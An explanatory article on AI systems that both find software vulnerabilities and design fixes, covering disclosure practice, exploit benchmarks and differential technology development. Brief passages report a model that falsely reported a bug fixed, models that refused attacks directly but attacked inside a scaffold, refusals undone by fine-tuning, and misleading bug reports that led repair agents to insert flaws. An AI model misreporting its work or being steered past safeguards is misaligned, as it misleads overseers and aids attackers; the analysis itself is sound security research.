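# Dual use of AI in finding exploits and designing fixes

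## What does it mean for one AI skill to serve both attack and repair?

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both harm and good. In computer security, the term is now used mostly about AI models that are good at finding mistakes in software. An attacker needs such a mistake to break into a computer, and a defender needs to know about the same mistake to correct it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma for policymakers in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Helpful requests to an AI system are hard to tell from harmful ones, so safeguards strict enough to stop attackers can also hinder defenders.

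### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, points out that they can enter at any stage from first design to final installation.

Suppose a programmer adds a few lines to a free library for opening video files and forgets to check that a number in the file is sensible. Companies build the library into their products, and nothing goes wrong for a long time because ordinary files never contain a strange number there. Such flaws can go unnoticed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.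 The FFmpeg flaw could also be dated to 2003, when the mistake entered the code, but it was harmless until a 2010 rewrite of the surrounding code made it a vulnerability.

Then somebody notices the missing check. The finder only suspects a flaw at this stage, and builds a proof of concept to settle the question. This is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real (in this case, perhaps, a video file that makes the program crash). An exploit goes further and is a working input or program that uses the flaw to cause harm or gain access. How much more work an exploit takes varies a great deal. Carlini and colleagues could crash FFmpeg with the flaw they had found but thought it would be hard to build a functioning exploit on it, and most of their model's successful exploits against the core of Linux had to combine two to four flaws.

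What happens next depends on who finds the flaw. A criminal or a spy keeps it secret and starts using the exploit. The flaw is then a zero-day, meaning that attackers are using it before a fix exists. Some sources define the term differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, whereas Carlini and colleagues apply the word to any previously unknown flaw. A zero-day exploit that works against a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

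A well-meaning finder reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the software and its fixes. Under the usual procedure, called coordinated disclosure, the finder does this privately and publishes the details after a set time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a fix arrives sooner, around 45 days after the fix. One version of this used to be called "responsible disclosure", but maintainers called finders irresponsible for publishing before a fix existed, and finders said the same of maintainers who took too long. CERT/CC therefore recommends the more neutral word "coordinated".

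The maintainer now writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw while keeping the software's functions. This work must also be kept private. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to arrange a private place for developing the patch and to keep an embargo list of the parties who hear about the flaw before the public does.

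On the day of release the flaw becomes an N-day. It is now public, usually with a fix, but it remains on each machine until the owner installs that fix, which some owners never do. The danger falls for people who update promptly, but it can rise for everyone else, because attackers now know that the flaw exists and can compare the old code with the new to find it. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days.

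### Attacker and defender side by side

Both sides begin with the same step and then part.

| Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | Finds the flaw |
| Builds an exploit | Writes a patch |
| Uses it on machines that still have the flaw | Tests that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else |
| | Ships the patch |
| | Waits for users to install it |

The left-hand column leaves out some of an attacker's work. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven steps, from scouting the target, through getting in and keeping control, to the intended theft or damage. Still, one person or group can carry out all seven. The work in the defender's column usually requires at least three parties: a finder, a maintainer and many users, who may not know that a product they own contains the software.

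Each handover takes time. When Anthropic's model reports a flaw in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse), company staff or an outside security firm first reproduce the problem and reassess its severity. They also check whether somebody has already fixed it before they write to the maintainer. A patch for a serious flaw takes a further two weeks on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Since October 2026, a project can opt to receive the model's reports immediately, without human review, through a free service described on Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, but it must then check them itself. Patching is faster when the same organisation finds the flaws and maintains the code. In three weeks, companies scanning their own code with one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to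 the absence of volunteers and disclosure procedures.

Attackers and defenders also face different standards of success. Many attackers can settle for an exploit that works on only some machines, but a patch fails if it stops the attack and also stops the product from playing videos. Attackers also have no reason to wait for a standard way to assure the quality of AI security tools, while Bengio and colleagues note that the lack of one slows adoption wherever reliability is essential.

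Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also separate steps, and for a while AI models were much better at the first. In early 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws that the model had found in the Firefox browser and asked it for working exploits. It produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced 181 working exploits on a rerun of the same test.

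### What AI can do as of late 2026

Agents, which are AI models given tools and allowed to take many steps on their own, now do much of this work. An agent looking for flaws reads the code, makes a guess, runs the program to check it, and tries again if it was wrong. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Open-weight models are not far behind the strongest models. In a July 2026 comparison, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that one of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was about level on security tasks with a closed model released five months before it.

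The newest official result, dated 1 December 2026, is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, although the builders had planted no deliberate way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists conditions that made the task easier: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Models have improved just as quickly at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source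 software* (2026), they went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's own scans have found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people have had time to review about 6,000. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that found critical flaws in browsers and operating systems and built multi-step exploits for them.

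Attackers have begun to use such help outside the laboratory. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time the company had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Google found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, and may have prevented the attack.

### One output, two uses

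Most dual-use technologies yield different products for different purposes. Bengio and colleagues mention a chemistry program that researchers designed to make molecules less toxic, and that others could use, with trivial changes, to make them more toxic. The same program can serve a drug company or a poisoner, but the drug and the poison are different molecules, and an inspector with the product can in principle tell which it is. Some safeguards in biology rely on that difference. For example, firms that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences.

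Attackers and maintainers may want the same thing from an AI that searches for software flaws, so it is harder to infer their intentions from what they ask for. The agents that Carlini and colleagues describe either report no flaw or deliver a report with a proof of concept and the steps for reproducing the problem. A maintainer needs that demonstration to distinguish a real report from the many worthless AI-written ones that open-source projects receive, to help judge how urgent the flaw is, and to check whether the patch works by running it again after the repair. An attacker who obtains the same file has proof that the flaw is worth the effort and a starting point for an exploit.

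Security professionals knew about this problem long before AI. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* compares schools of thought on disclosure that differ largely in what happens to the proof of concept. The finder publishes it with everything else under full disclosure, but withholds it under limited disclosure so that a fix can reach users before attackers work out the details. Coordinated disclosure also typically leaves it out of the public notice.

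Like the proof of concept, a full exploit and a patch can each serve both attack and defence. Carlini and colleagues might have concluded from reading the code that a standard protection would block any attack on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. They saw that the protection did not apply and that the flaw was urgent only when their model built a working exploit. A patch is also useful to attackers, since it points to the flaw on every machine that lacks it. The installed fix is about the only thing either side produces that helps the defender alone.

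Attack and defence are still different activities. Turning a file that crashes a program into a break-in takes more work, and an attacker has to stay hidden on a network, while a maintainer has to keep old features working. But when an AI model confirms that a suspected flaw is real, its output does not show whether the purpose is attack or repair. That depends on who owns the software and what the person asking intends to do next, and the model often has only that person's word for either.

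### Three proposals

Developers could try to remove a model's attacking skill and keep its repairing skill. If this worked, they could sell the model to anybody, and even publish its files, without worrying much about who used it. This is difficult because developers did not add the attacking skill on purpose. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. To remove only the attacking skill, a developer would have to isolate something narrower than the model's understanding of code.

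Another approach is to leave the skill in the model and control who gets access. Guo and colleagues recommended in 2025 that defenders get "early and differential access", meaning earlier, fuller or cheaper use of a capable model than other people have. Anthropic (2026) did a version of this in April with Project Glasswing, which opened Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and other selected defenders before any general release. How well this works depends on whether a company can tell security researchers from attackers, and on how soon unvetted people can get an equally capable model. Open-weight models are the obvious weak point because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, attackers can use them offline and without oversight.

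Another approach is to assume that attackers will get the skill at some point, and to advance repair faster than attack. That means putting money and talent into the right-hand column of the table, so that checking reports, writing patches and getting them installed all become easier. This is an example of differential technology development, the idea of developing technologies that reduce risk before those that raise it. Supporters can cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are also a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course "eventually", after a transition that may be tumultuous. Guo and colleagues likewise expected attackers to gain more in the short term, and thought that a coordinated effort could later give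 defenders the advantage. In October 2026, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen far enough.

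## What is the argument for advancing defence before offence?

The plan to speed up repair more than attack is a special case of an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about dangerous technology in general. He was thinking of engineered diseases and self-copying nanomachines, and he made the argument long before any AI could find a serious flaw in a program. It assumes that people will sooner or later build most of the dangerous things they are able to build, but that they can still influence what comes first.

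### Why someone will probably build it

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) named the pessimistic premise the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because researchers may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

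Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or feasible but never developed. Research might also end before the list is complete. And a capability, once obtained, need not be used in any particular way, or at all.

These exceptions offer little reassurance about AI that finds software flaws, because the capability already exists. It emerged as a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning, much as Bostrom's argument would suggest. A company that had decided not to build an AI that writes exploits could still have built one by improving its model's general programming ability.

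Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds a reason to expect dangerous technology even from well-meaning people: the unilateralist's curse, which applies wherever a single actor can impose the consequences on everyone. Suppose fifty laboratories could each release a dangerous tool that should not be released, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging this. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

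### Which bans have worked

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that any ban on a technology could be fully enforced if the technology had large commercial potential and needed no rare materials or big factories. Gaps in enforcement matter more when a single violation can do more harm. Imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but one release of a self-copying nanomachine could kill everyone. Software flaws are mostly like the chemicals, because one exploit can do a great deal of damage but its victims can usually recover. A restriction that prevents only some attacks is therefore still useful.

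Sandberg compared many attempts to hold technologies back, none of which was completely effective. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears low. Bans on human cloning have held because hardly anyone wants it. The general secrets of nuclear weapons got out, but governments could still restrict the materials, processes and key components. In 2006 the United States held back online gambling without outlawing it, by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments. Attempts to restrict recreational drugs, file sharing and, for several decades in Canada, margarine were less successful.

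The first two columns below list Sandberg's conditions for success and failure, and the third describes how they apply to AI that finds software flaws.

| Bans can work when | Bans tend to fail when | AI that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, or the use is obvious | People can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor | Training the strongest models takes large data centres, but anyone can run an open-weight model in private, and the use looks like ordinary debugging |
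| Few people want it | The incentives to get it are strong | Software companies, spies and criminals all want it |
| One body decides and enforces | Many regulators, developers or customers have a say | A small number of companies train the strongest models, but they answer to different governments |

The closest precedent for restricting AI models is the US government's use of export controls in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, out of concern about crime and national security. The controls largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to copy and send abroad. The files of an open-weight model are just as easy to copy and send.

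Sandberg also noticed that bans restrain research and business more than they restrain the technology. Researchers mostly work in the open and depend on grants, and companies fear lawsuits, but criminals are already breaking the law. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific study of the drugs while illegal producers kept inventing new ones. A general ban on AI that searches for flaws would probably stop maintainers and security firms from using it well before it stopped the people it was meant for, if it stopped them at all.

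In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. House locks do not stop a determined burglar, but people are right to have them. Nielsen's best example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Chips also meet Sandberg's conditions better than any other part of AI, because they are expensive, visible and made in few places. Restricting them could delay the next generation of flaw-finding models, but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

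### Changing the order

If a ban would only delay a dangerous technology, people can still influence whether defences against it arrive first. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies", an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

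The idea may be very old. Sandberg traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who taught besieged cities how to defend themselves in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. He also gives vaccines as an example of a defence that could have come earlier. There is no strong reason why people had to invent them after they began to cross oceans, and had vaccines come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed the Europeans to the Americas.

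*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's suggestion into a principle for governments and funders. Only the relative timing matters, so a funder who cannot slow the risky technology can still speed up its remedy. The paper's example is clean energy. Solar panels received sustained public funding long before they could compete with coal, and by Sandberg's account their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped.

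They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a coal-fired power station.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm it does. A vaccine does not alter the laboratory methods with which someone could make a virus, but it protects the people whom the virus would infect.
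- A substitute gives people the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

All three have counterparts in software security. Safeguards that make an AI model refuse to write exploits are a safety technology, and faster patching is a defensive one. A substitute is harder to imagine, because it would have to show maintainers where their flaws are without being equally informative to attackers.

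Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, also saw merit in a broad definition of technology that covers methods and the design of institutions. That definition suits this subject because coordinated disclosure is a set of habits and deadlines, and improving it may protect as many people as a new tool would.

### Foresight and influence

The principle is useful only to people who can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

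People have often been wrong about how a technology would affect war. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, and when it spreads slowly. AI that finds software flaws clearly meets only the first condition. The improvement in Anthropic's Firefox test was large, and open-weight models spread as fast as people can download them.

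He is even more doubtful about general-purpose technologies, whose many effects are hard to predict. This is a reason to apply the principle to particular tools, such as one that tests patches, and not to AI models as a whole. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a better general model will help defenders or attackers more, but the effects of a better patch-testing tool are much easier to foresee.

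The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show that governments can bring a technology forward, probably by a decade or more. But both were arms races that took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, so they are poor models for most fields. Sandberg expects money to achieve more when spent on neglected or simple technologies that already have a working core, and he remarks that "unglamorous is often a good sign". Software repair fits this description fairly well. A patch acts directly on the cause, a tester can check it by running the proof of concept again, and the basic methods have existed for decades. Repair falls short on another quality Sandberg looks for, the ability to spread easily to wherever the danger is, because a patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it.

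It is also late to start, since flaw-finding AI is already in wide use, but the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) concluded that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. The paper calls the approach "one lens" for generating options, which governments would then have to weigh against their other priorities.

### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought a similar idea to a much wider audience with his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, in which "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin likes technology and is uneasy about slowing it down, but he does not think the pursuit of profit alone will steer it in the right direction. *Regulating the direction of innovation*, by the economist Joshua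 Gans, gives this view some support. In his model of two competing lines of research, market forces direct too much effort to whichever line is ahead.

Buterin adds to Bostrom's argument a worry about who does the defending. When attack is easy, people look for a protector, who may never step down. A central authority can also be wrong, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, cites the years that the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He therefore wants defences that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His favourite example is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and, he thinks, freer as a result.

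Project Glasswing does only half of what he asks for. It accelerated defence, but a single company chose which defenders would get the model. Anthropic's later scanning service, which open-source projects can ask to join, comes somewhat closer, although the company still runs the model.

Buterin says that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), sandboxing (confining a program so that a break-in cannot spread) and secure hardware are becoming good enough to make much better computer security possible. He also proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a strong reason to install patches, which is the last and slowest step of repair. Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in most of the scenarios he models, though the result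 depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits.

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that there may not be enough time to build defences first, and he partly agreed. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He regards this as a stopgap because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to build defences.

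Buterin is less specific about who would pay for defensive work. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that markets have always supplied too little safety, because it benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin has designed several schemes for funding such goods, but he concedes that popular projects tend to win the money while obscure components that everybody depends on get none. This limits how much the schemes would help defence, since much of the software that most needs repair is obscure.

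### Can anyone tell defence from offence?

Nielsen's main complaint about the approach is that people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can destroy a country, but it also deters others from attacking first. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who keeps it from the other side. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective. He thinks this disagreement matters because funders are spending money according to these labels.

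Buterin accepts that any such classification will be imperfect, and Nielsen himself finds it reasonably clear for many existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. Sandberg replies that people argue much more about whether a technology is good or bad overall than about what would make it safer.

I would not be enough to answer Nielsen by calling flaw-finding AI defensive because defenders use it.

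An AI model that finds exploits and designs fixes is neutral in Bostrom's sense because it advances offence and defence at once, and he thought such developments were an advantage only when responsible parties were ahead. This objection to advancing defence first applies much less to the later steps of testing and installing patches. Those steps are different activities from breaking in, so a funder can support them without first deciding whether the AI model as a whole is defensive.

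### Does defensive research teach attackers?

People who study how to protect a system have to study how to break it, and they usually publish what they learn. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that in the young field of machine-learning security, attacks are easy and researchers regularly break new defences soon after they are published. A sceptic could conclude that the defenders should not have published their work.

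Schneier draws the opposite lesson from history. Cryptography looked just as hopeless in the 1990s, but it stabilised as people came to understand how attack and defence interact. Publishing the attacks helped make the defences good.

The comparison with cryptography only partly applies to software. Cryptographers can concentrate on a fairly small number of algorithms, and what they learn about one protects everybody who uses it. Software flaws are scattered across a vast number of programs, and a lesson about one flaw may not help with the next. Research that removes a whole class of mistakes resembles cryptography, so the case for openness is strong there. But a report on a single unpatched flaw is immediately useful to attackers, which is why coordinated disclosure keeps the details private for a while.

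### Can a strong defence make its owner dangerous?

In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed to shield the United States from long-range missiles. As Nielsen recounts, many analysts feared that this seemingly defensive plan would make the United States more willing to strike first, since it would be safe from retaliation, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. The equivalent in software would be a government that uses AI to find thousands of flaws, repairs its own networks and keeps the exploits for use against others.

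Buterin's answer is decentralisation, which works better for software than for missiles. When a maintainer fixes a widely used free library and publishes the fix, rivals and enemies can install it too, so nobody gains protection that the others lack. The danger comes from repairs kept secret, which is a good reason to prefer defensive work whose results everyone can use.

Defence may still protect people who do not deserve it. A police state can install the same patches as a hospital, which makes its surveillance system harder for dissidents to break into. Nielsen has a related concern that solving the problems of technology with more technology moves power towards those who understand it. Distributing defences widely does not remove either problem. The case for stronger defence therefore depends on hospitals, companies and private citizens gaining more from it than bad governments do. This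 seems likely to me, but the general argument does not establish it.

### What would have to be true of software flaws

The argument is conditional, and for software most of its conditions are matters of fact:

- Attackers will get comparable AI whether or not defenders use it. If they would get it mainly because defenders developed and published it, holding back could be safer.
- Defenders have some time before that happens, and it is long enough to write the patches and install them. A patch that exists only on the maintainer's computer does not count.
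- Extra money and talent can speed up repair more than they speed up attack. This is doubtful for work that only produces more proofs of concept, and more plausible for testing and installation.
- Repair uses up the attackers' supply of flaws. Maintainers would have to remove serious flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and the flaws they remove would have to be ones that attackers would otherwise have found.
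- Somebody pays for the repair of software that everyone uses and nobody sells.

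## Which skills do attack and repair share, and can they be pulled apart?

Extra effort can speed up repair more than attack only if some repair skills are of little use to an attacker. Pairing each attacking skill with a defensive one may not reveal such skills, because the two can differ in purpose while the underlying skill is identical. Staying hidden in a network can be paired with spotting an intruder, and scouting a target with monitoring one's own systems. Yet a program that probes a network for ways in does the same thing for the network's owner as for a criminal. The overlap is easier to judge one stage at a time.

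| Skill | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and guessing where it fails | Essential | Essential |
| Confirming the failure with a proof of concept | Essential | Essential |
| Building an exploit that works reliably | Essential for most attacks | Proves that a flaw is urgent |
| Moving through a live network unnoticed | Essential for reaching anything valuable | Lets hired testers rehearse a break-in |
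| Finding the root cause of a flaw | Can reveal that a patch is incomplete | Essential |
| Preserving the product's functions and testing for side effects | Almost none | Essential |

### Reading, guessing and confirming

In the video library whose programmer forgot to check a number, an agent has to follow that number from the file through the code and notice where a strange value would do damage. It then has to construct a file that passes every other check on the way. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that when nobody has marked the suspicious part of the code, the agent must understand the whole project and how data moves through it. The agent does the same work whether the person running it plans to exploit the flaw or fix it.

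The form of the code that someone searches for flaws gives a rough clue to whether they want to fix or exploit them. Maintainers have the source code, the text that programmers write, while outsiders often have only the finished program, which is much harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 therefore treats searches of source code as mostly defensive and searches of finished programs as mostly offensive. The clue is least useful for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too. Some defenders also study finished programs, for example to find out what a piece of malware does.

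### Turning a crash into a break-in

A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a flaw, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test that divides the steps from triggering a flaw to doing harm into 16 abilities on five levels. Each model received 41 already fixed flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws. On the standard set-up, only Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the engine, doing so for 21 of the 41 flaws. A model can therefore be good at confirming flaws and still be unable to exploit them.

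Making an exploit reliable is another skill that a maintainer seldom needs. For one of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended partly on luck. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one attempt at a real target, while a maintainer who wants to see the flaw can restart the program as often as necessary.

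Moving through a live network has even less in common with repair. An intruder looks for passwords, gets from one machine to the next and tries not to set off alarms. Companies hire testers to do this with permission. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system called ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of ten human professionals in a test on a real organisation's network of about 8,000 computers. It cost roughly $18 an hour, against $60 for a human tester. Such tests show the network's owner what to fix, but a criminal using the same system would save just as much money.

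Evading detection is probably the skill that most exclusively helps attackers, and public tests reveal little about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for triggering alerts. A model could therefore do well in these tests without being able to evade detection.

### What an exploit is worth to a defender

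Organisations have far more known flaws than they can fix at once. According to Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, about 48,000 were published in 2025, and many organisations have a backlog of tens of thousands of cases and take weeks to deal with one. An exploit helps them decide which flaws to fix first, just as it helped Carlini and colleagues judge how urgent the FreeBSD flaw was. Chauvin notes that the industry has begun to ask people who find flaws for a working demonstration instead of a long report.

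Most of this benefit ends once the maintainer knows the flaw is urgent. A second exploit, or a more reliable one, then adds little, while an attacker can use a reliable exploit on one victim after another. Chauvin therefore expects AI exploit-writing to strongly favour attackers in every use except checking and ranking flaws, as long as attackers have good flaws to work with.

To support this, Chauvin notes that around 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated "critical", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. He thinks most of the difference is because attackers did not have time to write the other exploits, and that AI would give them that time. The estimate assumes that critical flaws are practical to exploit, which is not always true, so AI could probably add fewer attacks than the comparison suggests.

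Live intrusion worries him more. Many small organisations have weak defences and have been safe mainly because skilled criminals had better uses for their time. Exploits should become scarcer as maintainers remove the flaws behind them, but intruders can also rely on reused passwords and badly configured machines, which software patches won't fix.

### What repair needs beyond finding

A maintainer who has a proof of concept still has to find out why the program crashes. If the proof of concept is a video file, blocking that file would stop the demonstration, but the missing check would remain and another file could cause the same crash. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives an example, from ordinary debugging, of the difference between fixing a symptom and fixing its cause. Given a real bug in a popular open-source tool, Opus 5 found the underlying cause and also fixed a case that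 the community's patch had missed. A competing model fixed only the symptom and reported that the bug was gone.

The patched library must also keep playing legitimate videos, including unusual ones that customers have used for years. Developers check this with regression tests, which retest existing features after every change. An attacker has almost no use for this work, because the victim has to deal with a broken product.

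A repairer with no attacking ability would do poor work. Shahriar and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a patch passed only if the original proof-of-concept exploit no longer worked. It exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems that had looked good on shallower measures. Other researchers wrote misleading bug reports that led repair agents to produce patches that passed the usual tests but added new security flaws. To catch such patches, a repairer needs some of an attacker's suspicion, but not the ability to write a reliable exploit or hide in a network.

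Academic research has concentrated on exploitation and on the skills that attack and repair share. Shahriar and colleagues examined 113 AI systems for security work and classed 60 of them (53%) as directly offensive or broadly dual-use. They conclude that the field is more a shared pool of capabilities than two opposing camps. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion because it combines tools that only attack with tools that serve both sides.

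Shahriar and colleagues' counts by stage are more informative. They found 52 papers on discovering flaws and 50 on exploiting them, but only 19 on repair and 10 on root causes (a paper can count towards several stages). Research on the later parts of an attack is also scarce, with 13 papers on what an intruder does after breaking in and 2 on keeping access to the network. They attribute this scarcity to ethical concerns and to models struggling to stay hidden for long. The counts cover what academics have published and are weak evidence of what governments or criminals can do.

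### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic said Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, and the technology news site The Decoder reported that the AI Security Institute gave the same explanation for both models. This makes it less likely that the ability was peculiar to one company's training.

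Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 still got better at them. In a test on open-source software, it found a way to trigger a flaw in 79.4% of the targets, up from 38.5% for Opus 4.8. In the Firefox test, the share of attempts that ended in a working exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%. A developer can therefore make a model much better at attacks just by making it better at programming. However, leaving out cybersecurity tasks does not remove what a model learns from the bug reports and patches in its general training data.

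The same tests contain a hint that the skill of finding flaws can be separated from the skill of exploiting them. Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger security model at the time, triggered flaws in 80% of the open-source targets, nearly the same share as Opus 5. But Mythos 5 built 13 complete exploits to Opus 5's 4, and it succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on Firefox. If a developer could deliberately widen the gap between finding and exploiting, maintainers might get a model that finds nearly everything but can exploit much less of it.

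Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are separate models whose training may differ in many ways besides security exercises, so nobody can be sure what caused the gap between them. The gap also disappeared when the AI Security Institute tested the models on simulated networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed one company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, and on a harder network it got a step further than any earlier model. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder can get far without inventing a difficult exploit. None of the tests required a patch, so they don't show whether Opus 5 kept its full ability to repair.

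Part of the attacking skill lies outside the model, in the scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model tools, divides up the work and keeps notes. Shahriar and colleagues believe the scaffold is the main source of offensive power. In one multi-agent system, success on the first attempt fell by a factor of 13 when its makers removed the part that coordinates the agents. The researchers' other evidence is that models which refused direct requests to attack did attack inside a scaffold, but this concerns willingness more than ability. The model clearly matters a great deal too, since every model in ExploitBench used the same scaffold and only one took full control. Even so, anyone who weakens a model's attacking skill has to expect others to rebuild some of it with a scaffold.

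### Attempts to remove only the attacking skill

Most safeguards leave a model's attack skills intact. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, or run a filter that blocks them. Anyone who has the model's files can switch off the filter, and Zhuo and colleagues point out that a little further training can undo the refusals.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to weaken the skill itself in Claude Opus 4.7. In a parenthetical remark in the announcement, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It did not describe the method there, or the effect on attack or repair.

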